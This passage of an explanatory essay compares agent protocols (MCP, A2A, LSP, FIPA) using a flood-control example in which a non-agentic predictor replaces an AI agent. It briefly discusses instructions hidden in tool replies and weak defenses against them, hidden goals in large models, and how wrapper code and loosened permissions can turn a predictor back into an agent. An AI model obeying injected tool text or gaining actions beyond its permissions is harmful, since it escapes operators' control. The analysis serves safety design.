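The agency could instead remove the agent and put the predictor in the host. When the duty officer asks about the weekend, the host follows a fixed rule to fetch the river level, the reservoir level and the rain forecast through three read-only tools. It then passes the results to the predictor. The officer sees the 2 percent estimate and decides what to do about the gates.

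The three servers need no changes, but someone has to write the host's rules and convert the tool results into the kind of statement the design requires. MCP makes it easy to do this conversion cautiously. The host has the server's name and the time of the call, so it can record that "the rain server returned 12 mm at 9 a.m.", which is true even if the rain gauge is broken. The predictor can then estimate how much rain really fell.

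The same method might help defend against instructions hidden in a tool's reply, since the host would record them as something the server returned. But Bengio and colleagues leave defenses against such attacks to future work, so it is not yet a dependable defense.

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose that in a wetter week the flood risk is 30 percent if the agency does nothing and 5 percent if it lowers the reservoir. The agency lowers the reservoir whenever the forecast reaches 20 percent. Any forecast of 20 percent or more therefore reduces the risk to 5 percent, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30 percent, so no forecast can match the resulting risk.

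The 2026 paper suggests that when no prediction would stay accurate once people act on it, the software around the Predictor can choose the one that comes closest. If "closest" means the smallest difference between the predicted risk and the resulting risk, the choice here is just under 20 percent. The agency would then leave the reservoir full, and the true risk would be 30 percent. The prediction would be off by only about 10 points, but the town would be in danger. The paper also allows explicit safety rules for deciding which predictions to release. A simpler solution is to use the `action` input to ask about both options, then show the officer that the risk is 30 percent if the agency does nothing and 5 percent if it lowers the reservoir.

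The predictor now answers the questions the agent used to answer, and a person does the rest of the agent's job. If the agent used to open the gates at three in the morning, the agency needs someone on the night shift.

### A service with an Agent Card

Other organizations might want the same estimates, such as a railway whose line follows the river. The agency could publish them as an A2A service, with an Agent Card that accepts and returns text or JSON and lists one skill:

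```json
{
  "id": "flood-probability",
  "name": "Flood probability",
  "description": "Estimates the probability of a statement about the river at Millbrook. Takes no other action.",
  "tags": ["flood", "forecast", "read-only"],
  "examples": [
    "How likely is the river to pass six meters before Sunday night?"
  ]
}
```

A2A already supports the exchange itself. The service can send a quick estimate as a plain message. If the Explainer needs time, the service can create a task and attach the result as an artifact. If the predictor withholds an estimate, the service should mark the task as completed and return `noprediction`, because a client might keep retrying a task marked as failed. The service should reject any goal a client sends, such as "keep the river below six meters".

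The card has no standard place to state that the reply will contain a probability, and the tag "read-only" is just a word the agency chose. Anyone writing an ordinary program to use the service would first have to agree on the fields with the agency.

If the agency had been running a question-answering agent behind this card, it could replace that agent with the predictor, and the railway might not notice. But the railway may have its own agent that reads the estimate and reroutes the trains, and the agency's change would not affect that agent.

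### What the protocols cannot express

A field for a probability is one of many things that MCP and A2A leave to their users. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) scores five protocols on six requirements for a group of agents to make decisions together under proper control. The requirements come from research on organizations and multi-agent systems and from standards such as the EU AI Act. A protocol gets two points for fully supporting a requirement and one for partly supporting it, counting only what its specification defines. MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12.

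| Requirement | What the protocol would define | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may join a group, and in what role | Absent | Partial |
| Deliberation | How members challenge and answer claims | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | How the group combines its members' positions | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent | How the result keeps minority views | Absent | Absent |
| Human escalation | When a decision must go to a person | Absent | Absent |
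| Audit | A record that lets others reconstruct the decision | Partial | Absent |

Kang and Diponegoro assessed MCP before the July 2026 rewrite. They gave it one point, for audit, partly because it had sessions, which the rewrite removed. Elicitation already let a server ask the user for information, but they did not count this as escalation because the protocol has no rule about which decisions a person must make. The agency's gateway could use elicitation to send borderline releases to the duty officer, but the agency would have to write its own rule for when to do so.

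The six requirements don't include uncertainty, though confidence appears in an example of escalation, where a decision goes to a vice-president if the group's mean confidence is below 0.6. That rule works only if confidence means the same thing for every member of the group. One model might report 0.6 as a tested probability, while another might give the same number with little basis.

MCP can carry a probability, as the schema for `estimate_probability` shows, and a client can check that it lies between 0 and 1. But different servers might call the field `probability`, `confidence` or `score`, and MCP has no standard way to mark which of these values are calibrated. The gateway's limit of 0.69 would be meaningless if someone replaced the predictor with a model that used a different scale.

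So uncertainty seems to be a gap, though a smaller one than voting or deliberation. A group vote needs rules about members, rounds and results, whereas an estimate needs only a few agreed fields, which an extension could define. Getting people to use the extension would be harder. Kang and Diponegoro point out that A2A's extensions can add new data and even new kinds of request, yet after more than six months they found no proposals for a governance extension.

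Their requirement about dissent also matters to anyone who uses several predictors. If three predictors put the flood risk at 2, 3 and 40 percent, the average is 15 percent, so the agency leaves the reservoir full under its 20 percent rule. A person who saw all three numbers would probably want to know why one was so high. Bengio and colleagues make their safety argument for a single Predictor and leave combinations to later work.

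### How much of the connectors' value a predictor can use

In the invented switching example, the agent was worth 10 on its own, and its 50 connectors added another 10. The newcomer was worth 12 on its own and cost 1 to switch to, so with all the connectors it won by 21 to 20. A predictor can't use the action tools, which accounted for about 65 percent of server downloads by early 2026. If the remaining 35 percent of downloads stands for 35 percent of the connectors' value, the predictor's total is:

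12 + 0.35 × 10 − 1 = 14.5

The user therefore stays with the agent. To find the break-even point, let s be the share of the value that the predictor can use:

12 + 10s − 1 = 20, so s = 0.9

The predictor has to be able to use 90 percent of the connectors' value just to tie.

| Share the predictor can use | Predictor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (its share of downloads) | 14.5 | 20 |
| 64% (its share of published tools) | 17.4 | 20 |
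| 90% | 20 | 20 |
| 100% | 21 | 20 |

The calculation assumes that downloads measure value, although they don't even measure use very well. It counts tools that read or analyze data as usable, and assumes that the predictor gets as much from each of them as the agent does and nothing from action tools. The break-even share depends heavily on the predictor's lead in own worth, which is only 2 points here. With a share of 35 percent, the predictor would win if its own worth were above 17.5, or if it got at least 2.6 times as much from each usable tool as the agent did.

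Users also differ widely from the average. A forecasting office with no dam to operate might need only tools that read and analyze, so it is already in the last row of the table. A company that mainly pays invoices may get almost nothing from a predictor. Replacement would probably begin with users like the forecasting office, even while action tools make up most of the total.

The largest assumption is that the user must choose one system. A company can keep its agent and add a predictor without losing any of the agent's 20 points. If adding the predictor also subtracts 1 point, the predictor needs to add only slightly more than 1 point of value, and a shared format helps keep that deduction small. MCP therefore makes adding a predictor much easier than replacing an agent with one, which fits LawZero's decision to start with a guardrail.

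Ordinary software could also carry out the predictor's answers. In this example, the action tools are worth 6.5 points, and the predictor needs 5.5 of them to tie with the agent. If the software could recover about 85 percent of the tools' value at no extra cost, the user would have no reason to prefer the agent.

### When software carries out the answers

The problem with this solution is that it may create an agent. Suppose that every hour, a program lists ten possible releases from the dam, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to keep the river below six meters, and opens the gates for the release with the best chance. The gates are the system's affordances, the predictor provides the intelligence, and the rule for choosing a release makes the system goal-directed. The whole system therefore has all three ingredients of agency described by Bengio and colleagues in 2025,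 even if the predictor has no goals.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build agents this way. They claim only that goals are unlikely to arise inside the Predictor. If a system needs agency, they want it to be in ordinary program code that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking proposed actions for harm. Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

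This is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals, which arises because nobody can read a large model's goals from its billions of internal numbers. An engineer can find the dam program's goal in one line of code, and can later change that line to protect a second town without retraining the predictor.

The reply is weaker if the visible goal is bad. The dam program's rule mentions only the river level at Millbrook, so the program would flood any amount of farmland to lower the risk there slightly. The guardrail would prevent this only if someone had listed flooded farmland as a harm. An engineer might well notice the omission in a program that chooses among ten releases, but it would be much harder to notice in one that runs a whole company and sends the predictor thousands of queries a day, including queries about which options to consider.

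How much this matters depends on what the surrounding program can do. If it can only choose among ten permitted releases on one river, the system is not much more of an agent than a thermostat that uses a good weather forecast. It becomes more agentic as people give it more tools and longer plans, and require fewer approvals. MCP makes each of these steps easy, because the dam's server receives the same `release_water` request whether it comes from a person, an agent or a program that follows a predictor's advice.

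Companies would also have a reason to take those steps. In the switching example, a predictor that only answers questions loses 6.5 points of connector value, and a short program could recover much of that. The agency can prevent this by giving the predictor's host read-only credentials, so that the dam's server refuses `release_water`. But the agency owns both the host and the server, so it can change the permissions whenever it wants to stop paying for the night shift.

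## Two earlier standards: the Language Server Protocol and FIPA

It is too early to know how MCP and A2A will fare, but two older standards have had time to succeed or fail. The Language Server Protocol (LSP), which Microsoft released in 2016, connects code editors to programs that analyze code. Most editors now support it, and the MCP specification names it as an inspiration. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that began in 1996, designed a common language for software agents, but it never spread far beyond research projects and closed systems.

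### One question from an editor

A programmer who sees the name of a function often wants to jump to the place where the program defines it. Most editors can't find that place alone, because they don't understand the programming language. An editor that supports LSP sends the question to a language server, a separate program that does:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "method": "textDocument/definition",
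  "params": {
    "textDocument": { "uri": "file:///flood/main.rs" },
    "position": { "line": 41, "character": 8 }
  }
}
```

The request gives a file and the position of the cursor. LSP counts from zero, so this is the ninth character of line 42. The server replies with another position:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 12,
  "result": {
    "uri": "file:///flood/gauge.rs",
    "range": {
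      "start": { "line": 6, "character": 3 },
      "end": { "line": 6, "character": 13 }
    }
  }
}
```

The editor opens `gauge.rs` and highlights the name on line 7. Both messages use JSON-RPC, which MCP later adopted. Only the file names are specific to Rust, the program's language, so the editor could send the same request to a server for Python or Java.

Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol* traces the idea to OmniSharp, a server for the language C# that several editors already used, and to Microsoft's server for TypeScript. Microsoft announced LSP with Red Hat and Codenvy on June 27, 2016, according to AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol*.

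Alex Kladov, who created rust-analyzer, a language server for Rust, disagrees with the usual explanation of LSP's success. That explanation uses the same arithmetic as MCP's, but counts editors and languages instead of applications and tools. In *Why LSP?*, Kladov points out that the connecting code was never most of the work. The plugin that connects rust-analyzer to Microsoft's VS Code editor has about 3,200 lines, and the one for Emacs has 1,200. Without LSP, each might need another 2,000 lines, which a volunteer could write in their spare time.

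Kladov argues that before LSP there was hardly anything to connect. Language designers didn't build servers because servers were hard to write and no editor was ready to use them. Editor makers didn't add support for servers that didn't exist. Microsoft could end this standoff because it made both languages and editors.

The same may be true of MCP, which would support the OpenAI commenter's view that MCP matters because so many companies are building servers for it.

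### How Rust replaced its language server

Rust's first language server, the Rust Language Server (RLS), ran the Rust compiler in the background and read its output, an approach DevClass describes as slow. A compiler can stop when it finds an error, but a language server has to analyze unfinished code and respond while the programmer is typing. The developers of rust-analyzer therefore built a new analysis engine that doesn't rely on the compiler.

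| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | RLS developers did most of their work |
| Early 2018 | Work began on rust-analyzer |
| February 2022 | rust-analyzer joined the Rust organization |
| July 1, 2022 | The Rust team deprecated RLS |
| September 2022 | RLS had its last release |

Users didn't have to do much. Rust Blog's *RLS Deprecation* (2022) told VS Code users to uninstall one extension and install another, and referred everyone else to the rust-analyzer manual. Rust's transition plan notes that installation varied more in other editors because independent developers maintained those plugins. Programmers didn't have to change their own code, and editor makers didn't have to support a second protocol. The team also left a tiny server in place of RLS that, according to Rust's *RLS Stub*, only displays an alert that RLS is no longer available.

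Even so, more than four years passed between the start of rust-analyzer and the end of RLS. The shared interface made the switch easy, but somebody still had to build a better server, and the Rust project had to agree to adopt it. Meanwhile, users could try the new server without waiting for an official decision.

Rust's *RFC 2912*, the proposal to make rust-analyzer official, says that the new server also had its own extensions to LSP and that some extensions of this kind later became part of the standard. This is an encouraging precedent for a predictor's developer who wants MCP servers to report margins of error, though rust-analyzer had many users who wanted its extra features.

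Agents won't necessarily be as easy to replace. RLS users didn't lose any major ability when they switched, because the new program did the same job better, whereas a predictor would do only part of an agent's job.

The two programs were also on the server side of the protocol. An agent that uses MCP is on the client side, like the editor in LSP. In MCP, the equivalent of the Rust change would be replacing one weather server with another. A2A is a closer match, because a travel company can replace the agent behind its Agent Card. Programs that use language servers without a person at the keyboard show how LSP works with an unfamiliar kind of client.

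### A protocol made for people at a keyboard

leanclient is a software library that lets other programs use the language server for Lean, a proof-checking language. leanclient's *Limitations of the LSP* complains of a "limited interface made for humans". Most requests need a line and a character. A person supplies these by moving the cursor, but a program has to calculate them, and many of the replies need further processing before they are useful. LSP didn't shut this client out, but it made the developer's work harder.

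Kladov traces this to a design choice he calls genius. In *LSP could have been better*, he explains that LSP requests correspond to parts of the editor's window. An editor sends separate requests for a file's outline and its foldable sections, although the server works out both from the same syntax tree, a map of the code's structure. LSP has no request for the tree itself, so a program that needs it has to get it some other way. This design lets very different languages share one protocol, because a server for any of them can produce an outline.

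Other critics say LSP favors the features of VS Code, its first editor. The abstract of an EclipseCon talk says Microsoft invented LSP with a strong focus on editing TypeScript in VS Code. A developer of the Haskell language server, quoted in *LSP* (2024), objects that only one person, a Microsoft employee, can commit changes to the specification. The developer also says new features typically appear in VS Code first and then enter the specification, with no open discussion in between.

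Kladov gives examples of what LSP leaves out. To reorder a function's inputs and fix every place that uses the function, the editor and the server need to go back and forth while the programmer makes choices. LSP doesn't support this, but an older protocol for Google's language Dart partly does. Dart's protocol also lets an editor subscribe to updates, whereas an LSP editor has to keep requesting some information or risk showing old results. Kladov thinks Dart's protocol is technically better in some respects, so LSP may be another case of a weaker technology winning. But he also thinks LSP left programmers much better off than before.

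MCP's process for changes is far more open than this, and its maintainers come from several companies. MCP could still develop the same bias, because most of the companies that propose features sell agents. Skills, for example, began as a feature of Claude.

### FIPA's language for agents

The plan for FIPA dates to December 1995, according to *A guided tour to FIPA* (Chiariglione, 1997). People from 26 companies met in London the following April, and five companies founded the organization in Geneva in September. FIPA chose four applications to start with: personal assistants, travel, broadcasting, and the management of communication networks. Developers had built about 60 proprietary agent systems by then, according to *Fipa Introduction* (Vidal, 2004).

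FIPA built its language on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a kind of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a soccer match, where a referee who says "foul" changes the state of the game and a player who says it does not. FIPA defined 22 such acts for software. Here is one of them, adapted from an example in the standard:

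```lisp
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name weather-desk)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name assistant))
  :content "weather (oslo, raining)"
  :language Prolog)
```

The first word gives the type of act. `content` holds the statement, and `language` gives its notation, here the programming language Prolog. The message structure standard, FIPA (2002), requires only the type of act in every message, though most messages are expected to also have a sender, a receiver and content.

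So far this looks a lot like MCP or A2A. The difference is in what `inform` means. In its library of acts, FIPA (2002) defines the message by what the sender (s) and the receiver (r) believe about a statement φ:

Condition for sending: Bₛ φ ∧ ¬Bₛ (Bifᵣ φ ∨ Uifᵣ φ)

Intended effect: Bᵣ φ

Bₛ φ means the sender believes φ. Bifᵣ φ means the receiver already believes φ or its opposite, and Uifᵣ φ means the receiver leans one way without being sure. The weather desk may therefore send the message only if it believes it is raining in Oslo and doesn't believe the assistant already has a view. It must also intend the assistant to believe that it is raining. Similarly, the sender of a `request` must not believe that the receiver already intends to do the job.

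Read literally, these rules exclude anything without beliefs and intentions. A rain gauge connected to the internet doesn't intend anyone to believe anything, and neither would a system like Scientist AI. But FIPA allowed a looser reading. It wrote in the standard that an agent's goals can be implicit in how a programmer wrote it, even if it is a simple database program. FIPA also acknowledged that it had not solved how to test whether a program follows the definitions. Vidal similarly objected that rationality is hard to test. In practice, a predictor could have used FIPA messages, and nobody could have proved that it broke the rules.

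FIPA's logic had a crude way to express uncertainty, which MCP and A2A leave to their users. An agent could represent a statement as uncertain but more likely true than false, so forecasts of 60 and 95 percent would look the same. To report a 2 percent chance of a flood, an agent would have had to put the number in the statement itself.

### Why FIPA faded

Companies tested the first specifications in field trials that ran until October 1998, according to FIPA. Developers later built JADE, a free platform for running FIPA agents in the programming language Java. JADE handled the messages but did not explicitly take their meaning into account. Developers created an add-on to address this, according to its programmer's guide. The add-on checks, for example, that an `inform` message contains a statement and not an action. Without it, a program could send `inform` as a plain label with no underlying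 beliefs.

FIPA itself had advised caution about the theory. Its standard recommends that developers follow set sequences of messages, and describes relying directly on the formal meanings as "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

FIPA had 56 members in June 2002 and finalized its main message standards that December. Two and a half years later it joined the IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards. *FIPA reborn* (2005), a blog post from that month, says the move came "after years of inactivity and decline" and that the specifications had failed to win wide support. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) found that research on agent languages of this kind peaked in 2003, at about 44 of every 100,000 computer science publications. Nobody seems to have made a similar count of products.

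The decline is well documented, and so is the difficulty of testing compliance, which FIPA acknowledged at the time. The reasons are less certain. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) attributes the decline to FIPA's ontologies, the formal vocabularies that define the words in a message. They took a lot of work, and although a message could name its ontology, FIPA had no method for matching the ontologies of two agents that used different ones.

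Petrova and colleagues put more weight on the agents' limitations. In their view, the programs of the time couldn't reason well enough to do anything valuable, so companies had little reason to adopt a complicated standard for connecting them.

The second explanation seems stronger. JADE's developers left out the most demanding part of the theory, and FIPA's standard let agents omit the ontology when everyone already understood the terms, but the language still didn't spread. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) attributes the limited use of KQML, an earlier agent language, partly to a lack of formal meanings for its messages. FIPA supplied those meanings and didn't do much better, which suggests that the amount of formality wasn't decisive.

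Both explanations rely on hindsight, though. Interviews with companies that tried FIPA and gave up would be better evidence. MCP spread within months once language models had made agents useful, but it is also much simpler than FIPA's language, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of useful agents from the effect of a simpler standard.

### How MCP and A2A compare

A2A resembles FIPA in its purpose and its examples. In one FIPA example, an agent refuses to book a flight from London to Munich because the customer's account doesn't have enough money. FIPA's messages for agreeing to a job, refusing it and reporting failure also have close equivalents among A2A's task states.

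But A2A describes what has happened to the job, which the client can observe, while FIPA describes what each agent believes and wants. For example, a FIPA `cancel` message means only that the sender no longer intends the other agent to do the job, and the sender needs a separate `request` to ask it to stop. In A2A, canceling is a request to stop the work. A service without intentions can follow A2A's rule, and a tester can check whether it did.

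A2A also replaced FIPA's formal statements with ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) warns that this makes agents less predictable and makes malicious instructions easier to hide. Ordinary language is also harder for predictors to use. Scientist AI, for example, needs clear statements that are either true or false, and "weather (oslo, raining)" is closer to one than a paragraph of chat. FIPA's format also records who made the statement, which helps a predictor treat it as a claim instead of a fact.

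MCP is more like LSP than FIPA. Both MCP and LSP standardize small requests, and both came from a company that made a leading product on one side of the connection. Unlike most LSP requests, many MCP calls change something outside the program that sends them.

| | LSP | FIPA | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2016 | 1997 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Typical message | A position in a file | A statement the sender believes | A tool's name and inputs | A job in plain language |
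| Sign of use | Support in most code editors | 56 members in 2002 | More than 700 million kit downloads a month | More than 150 supporting organizations |

The biggest difference from FIPA is the installed base. MCP has thousands of public servers and a large volume of tool calls, and A2A has working uses in Chinese phones and the big cloud platforms. A2A's total of 150 supporters is much the same kind of figure as FIPA's 56 members, so FIPA's history is a reason to give that total less weight. Petrova and colleagues add that Visa, Mastercard and Stripe are building payment protocols for agents. If those succeed, even more software will depend on agents.

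Few businesses relied on FIPA, so it could fall out of use with little disruption, and we can't learn from its history how hard it is to leave an agent standard that many people depend on. A similar loss of interest in agents would probably not remove MCP so easily, since companies could keep their MCP servers and use them with other kinds of software.

LSP is widely used, and its users have been able to replace individual servers while keeping the protocol. Kladov advises server developers to use LSP only to send data and not to organize their own programs around it, because something better might come along. VS Code already keeps LSP separate in this way. The editor has no built-in support for LSP, and each language's plugin includes its own copy of the LSP code. A company that treated MCP the same way could change protocols later without rebuilding the software behind its servers.

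People did not switch from a system that acts to one that only answers questions in either case. RLS users got a better version of what they already had, and most companies never had a FIPA agent to give up.
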